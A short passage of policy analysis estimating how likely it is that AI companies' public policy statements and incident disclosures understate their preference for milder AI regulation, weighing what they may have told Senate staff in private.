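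The estimate for milder rules is much higher for the policy statements than for the disclosures because a company reveals more about the law it wants when it asks for one than when it discloses a risk. The estimate for the disclosures isn't even lower mainly because Anthropic's incident disclosure supports pacing. A draft of that disclosure from August, before Coxon resigned, would show whether the sentence supporting pacing was there from the start.

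The range for the policy statements is wide because it depends heavily on what the companies told Senate staff in private. If OpenAI privately supported government auditors and a duty of care, the estimate for its appeal should fall well below 40 per cent. If either company publicly asked for strong rules while privately trying to remove them from the draft, the estimate should rise above 70 per cent.
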